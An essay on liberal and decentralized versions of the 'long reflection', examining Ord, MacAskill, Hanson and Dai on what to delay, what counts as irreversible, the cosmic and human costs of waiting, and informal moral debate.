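# Liberal and Decentralized Versions of the Long Reflection

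## What the long reflection is and why critics call it central planning

The long reflection is a proposed period in humanity's future, lasting at least centuries and perhaps a million years, in which people would work out what is valuable before permanently settling the long-term future. It would begin only after humanity had brought the main threats to its survival under control. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord introduced the idea between 2018 and 2020. Most discussion of it has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and that grew partly out of Giving What We Can, the charitable giving organisation MacAskill and Ord had co-founded.

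Critics see the proposal as a form of central planning. On their reading, humanity would stop at an agreed point, devote itself to one research project and then carry out the result, and someone would presumably have to prevent others from going ahead early. Defenders answer that the idea requires far less coordination and enforcement. The original wording is vague enough to support both readings.

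### Reasons for waiting

The argument begins with the history of moral belief. In a podcast interview published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill pointed out that earlier generations held, with great confidence, beliefs that now look abominable. Aristotle, whom MacAskill considers exceptionally clever and morally committed, defended slavery as a precondition for some people having good things in life. Kant ranked the races by moral worth and denied women a place in civil society. If thinkers like these went so wrong, MacAskill argues, it would be very surprising if present-day common sense were free of such errors, and later generations will probably look back on parts of it with horror.

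People who accept this are in a state of moral uncertainty, which means they are unsure which moral view is correct. MacAskill's rule for acting in that state borrows from ordinary decisions under risk. Suppose a beer has a 99% chance of tasting delicious and a 1% chance of killing the drinker. Drinking it is a mistake, even though it would most likely turn out well, because death is so much worse than a good beer is good. Similarly, MacAskill would have people assign a probability to each credible moral view, ask how good or bad an act would be if that view were true, and weigh the answers by those probabilities. The method has serious problems, several of which MacAskill lists himself. There is no common scale for comparing what is at stake under rival theories, and a one-in-a-million credence in a view that forbids lying absolutely can outweigh every other consideration. Even if these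 problems are never solved, the lesson for the long run is that someone who may be badly wrong gains a lot from learning more, provided she can still change course afterwards.

That proviso concerns option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until one knows more. Extinction is the most obvious way to lose it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. A civilisation can also survive but lose its options through lock-in, an event or arrangement that fixes values or institutions for so long that later people cannot change them. MacAskill's usual example is settling other star systems, since the settlers would carry the moral errors of their time with them. Later in 2018, he gave Perry another example in *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. A sudden leap to artificial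 general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might let the idiosyncratic preferences of a few people determine the whole future.

MacAskill also told Perry that small moral errors could have large consequences. Hedonistic utilitarianism counts only the quality of conscious experience, while preference utilitarianism counts whether people get what they want. The two theories recommend much the same things in the present world. But he thinks that with almost unlimited technology, the best arrangement of the universe could look very different under each theory, so a civilisation that chose the wrong one might miss most of the value it could have achieved.

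In its simple form, the option value argument is that humanity should survive and leave the moral questions to wiser descendants. Lukas Gloor points out in a 2018 article, excerpted at length in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), that this helps only if careful and well-meaning descendants end up in control. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people get a say. Gloor still gives the argument some weight, but his objection shifts attention from survival to the conditions under which people would deliberate, and concern about those conditions might lead someone to want a planner.

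MacAskill answers the objection about delay by comparing the length of the reflection with the length of the future. Humanity or its successors may last for billions of years, so he regards 10,000 years of thought as next to nothing, like the time a person spends thinking about her values before committing to a career. Spending 10,000 years out of a billion is like spending about seven hours out of an eighty-year life, and spending a million years is like spending about a month. When Perry raised the value that humanity loses while the universe's resources go unused, MacAskill agreed that it mattered but pointed out that the stars will burn for another hundred trillion years. The comparison with the length of the future is persuasive for someone who adds up value across all of time, but less so for the people who would live and die during the wait, about 400 generations if it lasted 10,000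 years. Any case for making them wait against their will has to rest on something else.

Wiblin teased MacAskill that humanity would end up devoting whole planets to academic philosophy. MacAskill admitted that the conclusion might look self-serving coming from a moral philosopher, but replied that anyone who rejects it must deny either that moral uncertainty should be taken seriously or that moral philosophy can make at least some progress. A critic can accept both premises and still object, because neither specifies who should do the reflecting or under what authority. MacAskill partly credits ethical reflection for the decline of slavery and of the subjugation of women, and no one organised that reflection as a phase of history.

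### The early statements, in order

In his January 2018 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill said the long reflection would begin once humanity had cut extinction risk to roughly zero and had far greater technology, intelligence and knowledge of the world than now. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. He did not want the process tied to any particular moral theory or method of finding one. He would promote only what looks good on nearly every view, such as greater intelligence, better empirical understanding, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. He added that somebody ought to work out the structure in more detail.

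By September, when Perry published the second interview, the figure had grown to "perhaps" a million years. Asked where society ought to be heading, MacAskill said the key thing was "to punt it", meaning to put the question off until people could answer it. Humanity should first make itself safe, perhaps also fixing poverty and other pressing evils, and then build a society that reflects as well as it can while keeping as many options open as possible. He firmly opposed telling obedient AI systems to find out what is right and do it, which he called reckless even though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find. AI systems could offer arguments, and perhaps create new and informative moral experiences, while human beings kept the judgement or handed it to machines only gradually.

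A more careful formulation came from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that MacAskill was helping to set up at the time of the first interview. *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019), as quoted by MichaelA, defines the long reflection as a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which human civilisation "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value", possibly with improved cognitive ability. It says such a period might be warranted before an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to attempt spreading to the stars. The institute left open whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in a situation that warrants a long reflection, and how to implement one if so. The critic Felix Stocker starts from the same definition in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. The October 2020 version of the agenda, *A Research Agenda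 for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020), also asks how likely future decision-makers are to use the resources of the cosmos in a way that would make people now willing to defer to them. This question is close to Gloor's worry.

In *The Precipice* (March 2020), Ord recommends that humanity proceed in three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving its potential. Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a forum post built around quotations from the book, explains that even a very low yearly risk practically guarantees catastrophe if it persists for long enough. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T. At a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years.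 To have a 99% chance of surviving a reflection of a million years, it would need to hold the yearly risk near one in a hundred million throughout. A longer reflection therefore needs stricter protection, and whatever arrangement provides that protection has to last as long as the reflection.

Ord guesses the shortest duration of the four, "centuries (or more)" before humanity makes major irreversible changes to its future, but he has the most ambitious aim. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post on the subject, quotes passages from the book in which the ultimate aim is "a final answer" to the question of which future is best for humanity. This would be the true answer if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise the one people would converge on through an ideal process of reflection. If convergence proves impossible, Ord would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining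 perspectives.

*Long reflection*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, reports that the main criticism concerns the sequence of the phases. Critics argue that almost eliminating existential risk will very probably require large and irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, which are the decisions people were supposed to save for the reflection. MacAskill's own list of things that are good on every view illustrates the problem, since it includes higher intelligence, while the wiki entry counts cognitive enhancement among the irreversible choices. If the critics are right, security and keeping options open trade off against each other from the start, and the first phase can't be cleanly separated from the second.

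### Why the same words support two readings

Much of the case for a central-planning reading rests on MacAskill's remarks in interviews. He told Wiblin that different value systems need a shared goal that everyone could point to and say "this is the purpose of civilization". He described tens of thousands of years in which humanity would "not really do anything with respect to moving to the stars", nor try to build civilisation in one particular way. He told Perry that it would be very promising if the political leaders of just the United States, China and Russia accepted the need for a long reflection. In *William MacAskill*, a conversation with Fridman, he called the long reflection an indirect utopia, a time after scarcity when people debate ethics before any drastic act of lock-in. Readers who combine these remarks will picture one civilisation with one purpose, and heads of government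 agreeing to it.

Ord's use of "we" has a similar effect. He writes that "we" will have room to breathe and will reflect on what "we" truly desire, and *Reading List Preview* asks who that is. Ord also compares the long reflection to the Renaissance. *Reading List Preview* replies that humanity never voted for the Renaissance. A fairly small group of artists and thinkers made it happen, and people only later treated it as the character of an age. The comparison could equally help defenders of the long reflection, since nobody had to run the Renaissance.

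Other remarks in the same sources are hard to reconcile with a central planner. MacAskill's first requirement for the structure is to "have as little locked in as possible", which rules out an official doctrine and, on a strict reading, a permanent authority. The shared purpose is only a halfway stage, chosen because people who disagree about everything beyond it could all endorse it. He allows that some disputes may never be resolved, in which case part of civilisation might pursue art and flourishing as common sense understands them while large parts of the rest pursued pure bliss. The ten billion debaters also fit poorly with the idea of a council of experts, though they fit mass mobilisation rather well.

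MacAskill's ideal version in 2018 was a coordinated one, but when Perry asked how likely it was, he said that so well orchestrated a process was very unlikely. He expected by default that billions of people in many nations would not manage anything so carefully coordinated, and cited the eradication of smallpox as proof that large-scale cooperation is possible but rare. He then described a view on which coordination hardly matters. On this view, if the correct morality attracts people strongly enough, even a chaotic, warring, half-feudal civilisation might converge on it, given enough time and reasoning power. He said he was probably not that optimistic himself.

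*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who avoids the term "long reflection" because reflection might be an ongoing process far into the future rather than a distinct phase.

### Three charges

One objection to the long reflection is that a pause covering the whole species would need a body to run it, deciding when it starts, which steps count as irreversible and when people have reflected enough. The economist Robin Hanson argues that ordinary changes, each harmless alone, accumulate into irreversible ones, which would widen that body's task.

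Critics also expect coercion. Some people will have already made up their minds, and others will have no interest in moral philosophy. The arrangement fails if it cannot hold back those who want to go ahead, which is Stocker's point about defectors. *Reading List Preview* adds that people who have reflected for a very long time may come to blame all disagreement on a lack of reflection and lose their sympathy for those who disagree.

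The remaining criticism is that the long reflection would be final, which could happen in two ways. People might never reach moral agreement, so that a temporary regime becomes permanent, as Hanson fears. Or humanity might settle on an answer and carry it out everywhere it can reach, over the objections of anyone who still thinks it mistaken.

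## Delaying only a few irreversible steps

Ord answered the charge of central planning in the summer of 2026, in comments on a post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) objected that the term "long reflection" suggests humanity's main problem is a lack of time to think. He believes the deeper problem is that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, fail to notice how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate. He concludes that they aren't ready to build extremely powerful technology, and that correcting these flaws will take a long process that may fail. Ord replied that he saw Dai's proposal and his own as parts of the same thing, and in the exchange that followed he specified what he would delay.

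### What Ord would delay

Under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, as Ord describes it, people would delay technologies and choices that could cause an existential catastrophe. They would put off each one until they were sure that its risk was low or unavoidable, or until they had worked out a low-risk version. They could then adopt the ones they judged worth adopting. His examples are superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field, and humanity's spread throughout the galaxy. Ord wrote that critics such as Hanson attack a "straw man" in which every new technology or choice must wait until someone proves it safe or the whole reflection ends. He says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed that.

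In this minimal version, most of life carries on as before. Ord wants people to develop "lots of narrower and safer tools" in place of superintelligence, and gives Wikipedia, theorem provers (programs that find or check mathematical proofs) and the software package Mathematica as examples. Science would continue too, because people need to know what is physically achievable, and what each route would require, before they commit to one. He also opposes giving the moral debate a formal structure.

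The minimal version has no single end date. A society could approve one step after three hundred years and another after five thousand, and it could approve the first without worldwide agreement about the meaning of life. That removes much of the planner's job as Hanson pictures it, though someone still has to decide when people are "sure" that a risk is low. Ord doesn't say how sure they must be, or whose judgement counts.

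Dai disagreed with Ord mainly about the order of events. Dai thinks humanity can't reach existential security, the first of Ord's three phases, until the correction is mostly finished, because people as flawed as they are now might lead the process into a dead end or stop it early out of collective overconfidence. Ord still thinks his order is roughly right, and that humanity should deal with current dangers and build good defences before it settles down to think. He concedes that "first eliminate all the traps, then reflect" is a simplification, and expects most traps to close slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. The minimal version depends heavily on this expectation, since it leaves people free to do nearly everything and relies on them to spot trouble as it develops.

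### How far the earlier texts support him

Ord is right about his own book on the central point. *The Precipice* states that humanity need not finish the reflection before moving forward. It does need to be confident enough in "the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each "bold and potentially irreversible action", by which Ord means an action that could plausibly fix substantial parts of the future. The 2020 book therefore already allowed such actions to go ahead one at a time. It also allowed some flexibility about the means of delay. In an endnote, Ord suggests that humanity might put off its ability to choose certain options, or require a large supermajority for them, without ruling them out for good.

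The book's list of bold actions was longer, however, and included genetically improving human biology and giving people the freedom to take on a great diversity of new biological forms. The 2026 comments mention neither. The test has also changed. In 2020 people had to be confident about their goal, which is a moral question, while in 2026 they have to be confident about the risk, which sounds more like engineering. The two overlap because Ord counts a bad permanent choice as an existential catastrophe, and nobody can assess that kind of risk without some view of what is good. Still, the comments suggest a much lighter process than the book does. *Reading List Preview* reproduces a note in which Ord equates major irreversible changes with "committing ourselves to one vision or another", which is closer to the heavier process. Ord told Dai that his views had evolved but were continuous with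 the book, and described the difference as sharpening and a change of emphasis.

MacAskill's early interviews, which MichaelA quotes at length, only partly support Ord. MacAskill never proposed a general ban on new technology and wanted to delay only large steps such as settling the stars. His 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, similarly recommends spending "many centuries" on reflection before people take irreversible steps such as spreading across the stars.

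Ord and MacAskill seem to have differed on whether the long reflection would come before superintelligence. Ord told Dai that he had pictured it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too. But in the Perry interview, MacAskill described a time when people had already solved the problem of controlling AI and "lapdog AIs" were running the economy. Perry summed up the order as he understood it: people would solve the technical control problem on the way to general AI and perhaps superintelligence, and the reflection would follow. MacAskill agreed, saying "then comes the million years of philosophy". So MacAskill's version may have relied on superintelligence, the first technology on Ord's list of things to delay. A forum commenter who was partway through *The Precipice* noticed the tension too, wondering how a long reflection could be compatible with human-aligned AI, since such a system could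 presumably speed up the thinking until it was no longer long.

This disagreement affects whom the minimal version would restrain, and when. If superintelligence already exists and is under control, delaying a few steps means restraining people who want to launch starships. If superintelligence is itself the step to delay, the restraint falls on an industry that is trying to build it now, and it has to begin before humanity has reached existential security, which makes the proposal look more like part of the first phase of history than a second phase.

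It is understandable that critics read a wider ban into these texts. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical post on the EA Forum, grants that the proposal does not clearly prohibit economic growth. But it considers harsh anti-growth attitudes a natural interpretation, and one that future generations might adopt if nobody pushed back. Even a ban limited to interstellar settlement would eventually cap resources. The post's deeper concern is that people who deliberate under such constraints lose touch with reality, because necessity has often driven progress. It argues that primitive tribes could become only so self-destructive before they could no longer hunt, and that war rewarded groups that understood the world. The minimal version answers most of this, since a society that keeps trading, inventing and competing still faces those pressures, and the cap on resources is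 very distant.

### Hanson's argument from accumulation

Hanson argued in 2021 that a serious attempt to prevent irreversible change would have to reach much further than its proponents expect. His argument does not depend on anyone having proposed a ban on all technology. He quoted the relevant passage of *The Precipice*, including the words about bold and potentially irreversible actions. Stefan Schubert posted excerpts from Hanson's argument on the EA Forum that October.

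Many small, local choices and desires are correlated because people copy each other, respond to the same prices and form expectations about what others will do. Hanson argues that within a few decades, these correlated choices often add up to changes so broad and deep that they would be extremely hard to undo, even where undoing them is possible in principle. Anyone who wants to prevent irreversible change for centuries therefore has to control ordinary life, not just a few dramatic projects.

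Preventing all practically irreversible change would require global coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than is needed to deal with a few exceptional and localised dangers such as nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve to be called world government.

He adds that the attempt would change people. A society that allowed only the changes needed for philosophical discussion would get used to being static, and many of its members would come to see a static world as proper, or even ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent that, and the arrangement might last forever. People would have adopted a very definite set of values while trying to avoid committing to any.

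Hanson concedes that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to allow a bit more time to consider especially important future actions. But he thinks preventing change wholesale over many centuries is inconsistent with anything like the familiar world.

The minimal version builds on this concession. It delays work in two limited areas, superintelligence and galactic settlement, so that people can think about especially important actions. If people can identify such projects and monitor them as they do nuclear weapons, Hanson's argument that controlling ordinary choices would require world government no longer applies. To that extent Ord's complaint is fair, because Hanson's most alarming conclusions concern a policy of preventing *all* lasting change.

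But Hanson's concession covers only limited areas for limited times, and the minimal version meets only the first condition, since Ord would ideally like thousands of years. Even a ban on one technology, if it lasted three thousand years, could produce the change in attitudes that Hanson describes, as institutions, careers and perhaps religions grew up around it. Ord partly recognized this difficulty in an endnote to *The Precipice* (2020), where he acknowledges that a commitment to avoid catastrophe is itself a small lock-in, which humanity would accept to prevent larger ones. He proposed making the commitment very difficult to overturn but not absolute, as constitutions do. This would allow later changes, but it would also give a determined minority the veto that Hanson fears. Making the commitment easier to overturn would weaken the protection against rash majorities.

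Some of the disagreement is about whether a long reflection is desirable, not whether it is feasible. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by copies of human minds on computers. In the forum thread, he said he would prefer an unconstrained version of that world to an eternal long reflection, and he doubted that any constraints people imposed after a reflection would improve matters. Several commenters took this to be a difference in values. Someone who doesn't expect reflection to improve later decisions has little reason to support even a short delay with few downsides.

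### What counts as irreversible

One defender in the same thread replied to Hanson that a long reflection could allow very many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, provided they are reversible in principle and people keep seeking the truth about where to go in the long run. It would strictly rule out only changes that nobody could undo even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on the cost and coordination that reversal would take. If one allows enough of both, he wrote, it isn't clear that any choice is irreversible except total extinction.

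Each side has proposed a rule that sounds workable. Under the in-principle rule, people may do anything that someone could conceivably undo. Under the cost rule, they must put off whatever would be too expensive to undo. The in-principle rule seems to require delaying only a few steps, with little government. If Hanson is right, though, the only item on the list is extinction, which people would want to avoid anyway. The cost rule would delay more, but it needs a threshold, and a low enough threshold would include the ordinary changes that Hanson says nobody can stop without tyranny. Three cases help to show what the two rules imply.

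**Interstellar settlement.** Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far a ship or signal could travel given that space is expanding. Anything sent out now could still come back from at most about 8 billion light years away. Our galaxy is only about 100,000 light years across, so physics would allow settlers anywhere inside it to receive a message to come home and obey it. The in-principle rule therefore permits the galactic diaspora that Ord gives as a leading example of what to delay. In practice, a recall could take tens of thousands of years to arrive, and the settlers' descendants might refuse. Only persuasion or war could then undo the settlement. The cost rule easily covers a hundred self-sufficient worlds, but not a small base that depends on supplies from Earth and is cheap to bring home. The launch of a self-sufficient settlement would be a reasonably clear place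 to draw the line, and people elsewhere could see it happen.

**Radical life extension.** Treatments that people must keep taking are reversible in principle, since everyone could stop. But stopping would kill everyone who had come to depend on them, and no society is likely to choose that. The treatments might also have lasting political effects, because people who live for centuries can keep their property, offices and opinions for as long. By the cost rule, life extension looks irreversible soon after it becomes common. A delay would be awkward to enforce, because life extension would develop out of ordinary medicine. One participant in the forum thread thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease and on drugs that clear out ageing cells while forbidding, for thousands of years, anything that raises life expectancy beyond 120. Another commenter on Hanson's argument proposed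 that people first aim at lives of 10,000 years and use that time to decide whether they want a million.

Ord's test gives a different answer from either rule because it concerns existential risk. A therapy that lets people live to 150 doesn't obviously threaten humanity's potential, unless it helps a ruling group stay in power indefinitely, which a society might prevent with term limits. So life extension could probably go ahead under the 2026 wording. The book's remarks about altering human biology suggest more caution, though Stocker suspects that human enhancement is one of the steps humanity would need to take before it was safe enough to reflect.

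**A gradual change of culture.** Hanson's argument is most convincing when applied to gradual cultural change. Suppose that over eighty years most of the world's smaller languages fall out of use, and with them much of the way of life they carried. Recordings and grammars survive, so people could revive the languages, as they revived Hebrew for everyday speech. But each revival would take committed people decades, and reviving thousands of languages would take more effort than anyone is likely to make. The in-principle rule permits the change, but the cost rule, applied consistently, forbids it. Enforcing that ban would require supervising how parents talk to their children.

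No defender of the long reflection can want such supervision. Ord told Dai that he sees the reflection as a continuation of the messy moral improvement that philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have brought about over thousands of years. A ban on lasting cultural change would ban that process. The minimal version therefore has to exempt culture, however hard cultural changes would be to reverse. The risk is that a culture might drift until people no longer care about reflecting, or until they allow dangerous steps without much thought. One commenter under Dai's post raised the idea of holding later generations to the values of 2026 so that some "crazy totalizing memeplex", an all-consuming set of ideas, could not take over. The same commenter acknowledged that if past civilisations had done this, they would probably have locked in the obedience of wives.

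The three cases suggest that irreversibility alone does not give Ord's short list. The word "radical" distinguishes his examples, which are steps that someone must take deliberately, that others could in principle see coming, and that put the whole future at stake. Galactic settlement has all three features, cultural change lacks the first, and life extension has them only in part.

Superintelligence is the most important case for the minimal version, but it is doubtful whether it fits. It certainly meets the condition about stakes. But it may arrive through a long series of ordinary improvements to useful software, each no more radical than the last, just as long life may arrive through a series of ordinary medicines. Ord's distinction between narrow tools and superintelligence works only if people can find a line somewhere along that path. If they can, the minimal version is a limited measure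 of the kind Hanson allows. Otherwise, delaying superintelligence will require watching a great deal of ordinary research, and Hanson's argument about accumulation will apply here too.

Timing adds to the difficulty. A participant in the forum thread pointed out that, according to most forecasts, the question of general AI will be resolved within a century or two, while Ord imagined a reflection lasting several centuries. Unless the delay starts early, the conclusions may come too late to matter.

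### What waiting costs in galaxies

Even a narrow, enforceable delay might cause too great a loss. Defenders usually measure the loss by how much less of the universe humanity could eventually reach. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, distant galaxies are constantly passing out of reach, and a civilisation that sets out later can reach fewer of them.

Ord works out the rate. A signal that left Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, a region that holds about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume goes with the cube of the radius, a small proportional change in the radius produces a change three times as large in the volume:

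yearly loss ≈ 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Slower ships reach fewer galaxies, but the share lost through delay is roughly the same at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. The table gives Ord's figures for the longer delays and extends his rate to 10,000 years.

| Length of delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost (approximate) |
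|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 30,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3 million |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 30 million |
| 100 million years | 2% | 300 million |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 3 to 4 billion |

If humanity reflected for 10,000 years, it would thus lose one part in 500,000 of what it could reach, and if it reflected for a million years, one part in 5,000. Ord told Dai that he would ideally want thousands of years, and that he had calculated millions of years as the upper bound before humanity starts losing appreciable fractions of the future. In the table, the loss rises in a nearly straight line with no sudden jump at that point, reaching about 0.1% after five million years and 1% only after 50 million. In the 2021 paper Ord was more relaxed, writing that it may not matter much, proportionally, if humanity waited "millions or tens of millions of years". His upper bound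 is best read as a cautious round figure.

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of using the universe well if it sets out now. On these figures, waiting 10,000 years breaks even if it raises that chance to about 50.0001%. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore rejected the "grand strategy of haste" that the receding galaxies might seem to call for.

If the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe during the wait is one in ten thousand, the expected loss from that risk each year is 500,000 times the loss from galaxies becoming unreachable. Even at one in a hundred million, roughly the level that a million-year reflection requires, it is still fifty times as large. So the lost galaxies are almost never the reason to hurry. A much stronger reason is any danger that persists while people wait and that they could have escaped by moving on.

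Settling other worlds might help humanity escape some dangers. Ord notes in the same paper that a civilisation with independent settlements on many worlds would be much more robust to disasters, just as a species outlasts its members. A commenter in the Hanson thread objected that if most of the remaining risks are local, a long reflection forces humanity to stay in one place contemplating them. Defenders can reply that superintelligence or a spreading ideology might travel as far as the settlers do, and Ord makes a similar point about war and ideology while settlements remain in contact. But distance is a good defence against other dangers, such as a collision or an engineered plague, so the case for delaying settlement depends on first reducing those risks to a very low level by other means.

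### Bostrom's argument and its assumptions

The reasoning behind these comparisons goes back to the astronomical waste argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2003. Stars across the reachable universe are burning now, and their energy could support vast numbers of worthwhile lives, so each year in which nobody uses it means the loss of many such lives. This loss is huge in absolute terms but tiny as a share of the total, because the resources will last for billions of years. An existential catastrophe would forfeit all of them, so somebody who wants the greatest total of good lives should put safety well ahead of speed.

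Pablo (2023) illustrates this with round numbers in an EA Forum wiki entry. Failing to arrange the universe in the best way for a decade might waste a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would waste a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times more.

A defender in the Hanson thread extended the argument, arguing that launching a superintelligence with humanity's 2025 values might itself turn out to be an existential catastrophe, judged by what later people would value. On this view, a wise and capable society would then wait for millennia before doing it. Unlike Bostrom's argument, this extension assumes that waiting would improve people's values, and Hanson rejects something very close to that assumption.

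Bostrom's argument also rests on several assumptions that a critic can reject. One is that value adds up, so that twice as many good lives are twice as good. Another is that failing to bring people into existence is a loss comparable to harming people who already exist. A third is that the distant future matters as much as the present. Someone who discounts future value at 1% a year will think that a century's delay destroys almost two thirds of the value of whatever it postpones, but will hardly care about the distant future in the first place. The last assumption is that a settled universe would be good. For anyone who expects it to contain more suffering than happiness, the delay is a benefit.

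Ord's figures also assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating at a rate fixed by a constant. He warns that this isn't settled science and that the limits may not hold if the model fails. He also suggests that burning stars waste less than it might seem, because less than 0.1% of their mass will ever leave them as starlight. If people learn to extract a reasonable share of the energy in ordinary matter another way, such as by dropping it into black holes, the light lost before they reach the stars will be insignificant.

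### What waiting costs people alive now

Delaying galactic settlement would barely affect people alive today, because none of them will visit another galaxy whatever humanity decides. Delaying superintelligence could harm them a good deal if it would have cured diseases, ended poverty or lengthened their lives. The share of the reachable universe lost to a delay is therefore the wrong measure of its effect on them. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay supporting the long reflection, describes the core of the idea as "very modest and even a bit trivial" because it asks only that people think carefully before decisions of cosmic significance. One reader objected that it would also be a catastrophe if everybody now alive died during the reflection, and that this should put some limit on how long people are willing to reflect.

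An example shows why the two measures differ. Suppose a woman with forty years left to live cares only about her own lifespan, and superintelligence would either kill everyone or give her a thousand more years. If the chance of disaster today is 20%, going ahead gives her 800 expected years, compared with forty otherwise. If ten years of careful work would cut the chance to 10%, she should wait, because she would get those ten years and then 900 expected years. But if the wait lasts more than forty years, she dies before she can benefit. She would therefore accept the 20% risk today rather than wait a century, however safe the technology became by then.

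Most people are less selfish than the woman in the example and would also count the interests of their children and grandchildren. That pushes the acceptable delay from decades towards a century or so, still far short of Ord's thousands of years. The example's numbers are invented, and she would accept a longer delay if her chance of a longer life were lower. Still, short delays that reduce risk quickly can benefit both the living and the distant future, while a delay of several thousand years has to be justified by the interests of people who don't yet exist. Hanson's "limited times" are short enough to benefit both.

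Ord's main answer is that people living through a delay would still see progress, because narrower tools could deliver many of the benefits. He thinks that in an ideally managed world nobody would need to bear the risk of developing superintelligence. A participant in the Hanson thread was also untroubled by a moratorium lasting decades, expecting people to still eradicate poverty and make headway against most major diseases, only more slowly. A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* thought that advocates of a pause might have to argue something more concrete, for example that the AI of 2031, applied widely and developed no further, would be enough to cure cancer and give the whole world an American middle-class standard of living. Nobody in the exchange offers evidence that it would be.

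## Continuing moral debate without a formal plan

A short list of postponed steps leaves open what people should do while they wait. In his exchange with Dai under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord answers that people should continue the "very messy process" by which they have improved their morals over three thousand years, and take care not to cut it off.

### Why Ord wants no formal structure

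Ord relies mainly on the historical record. Philosophy advanced over those three thousand years without a formal structure, often when only a tiny, disconnected group had the ability and freedom to think about such questions. A large, educated population in constant contact, with thousands of years ahead of it, ought to do better.

Ord believes there are ways to improve on the laissez-faire approach, but he would be cautious about them because formalising the process might make humanity more likely to get stuck. He doesn't describe how that would happen, but one possibility is that a body organising moral debate adopts a mistaken view. Because that body decides which questions are open and whose contributions count, the people most likely to notice the mistake would have the least standing to object. Ord's informal approach also explains why he worries less than Dai about a bad start, since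 a process with no initial design can't have a fatal flaw built into it at the outset.

The historical record only partly supports this reasoning. It shows that progress is possible without an overall plan, but nobody has tried a planned reflection, so there is nothing to compare it with. Churches, universities, courts and parliaments also had charters, rules and powers to punish, though no single body stood above them all, so history is better evidence for decentralisation than for informality.

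Ord claims that if people remove traps and then give the process long enough, "we should get there". A trap is a condition that a civilisation can enter but not leave, such as a dictatorship with the technology to suppress every future revolt. Ordinary mistakes matter much less, because later generations can correct them. But Ord concedes that people can't remove every trap before they start, so his claim also requires them to recognise the remaining traps while they can still avoid them. Dai doubts that they have the judgement to do this.

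### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Dai published *The Long (Self-)Correction* on 24 July 2026, offering the name as an alternative to "AI pause" and "long reflection". He objects that "pause" doesn't specify how long people should stop or why. He objects to "reflection" because of eight human flaws, which he lists.

Three of the flaws concern philosophy itself. People have no workable moral framework, since theories based on consequences, duties or virtues all have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it even in principle. Two more concern self-knowledge. People overrate their competence, and they underrate the whole problem, which makes them quick to accept partial solutions, such as building AI that obeys a favourite moral theory. The last three concern motives. Morality works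 in practice as a status game that usually discourages careful thought. The pursuit of power and rank drives much of human behaviour, but hardly anyone discusses it. People are also easily led astray by flattery, hero worship or philosophical systems that merely sound plausible.

More time helps people who reason roughly well and can recognise their mistakes, but people who reason badly and feel sure of themselves may use it to develop their mistakes further. A debate in which people gain status by sounding righteous won't necessarily improve with time either. Dai chose these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with help from AI or enhanced intelligence. In a separate forum comment, he suggests that a solution would take at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, and that the answer would have to convince everyone. He thinks the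 status problem may never go away, because people lose status by admitting that they seek it.

A commenter under Dai's post gave another reason why thinking may not be enough. People can't reliably tell by reflection alone what they would value in circumstances nobody has experienced, just as a school pupil might sincerely want to become a doctor because her parents would be proud, train for ten years, and discover in her first month of work that she hates it. The result of reflection may also depend on arbitrary details, such as whether someone reads Western or Eastern philosophy first. The commenter preferred small steps, with time to observe and argue after each one.

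Others disputed the list. One commenter argued that there is no missing moral framework to discover, because moral rules began as habits that let some tribes cooperate and survive, and philosophers' theories are rough summaries of them. The same commenter suspected that status rewards and deference to institutions help hold society together, so trying to correct them could do damage. Ord was sympathetic to Dai but unconvinced, and said he did not know how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The difficulty is that no one has a better philosopher to compare humans with. Dai instead points to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 badly damaged effective altruism, and to the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He thinks both tried to have the greatest possible impact while taking their own philosophical and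 strategic competence for granted. His critic replied that FTX looked like fraud and bad incentives. That is fair, but people who trusted the company's founders because of their moral philosophy would still illustrate Dai's point about manipulation.

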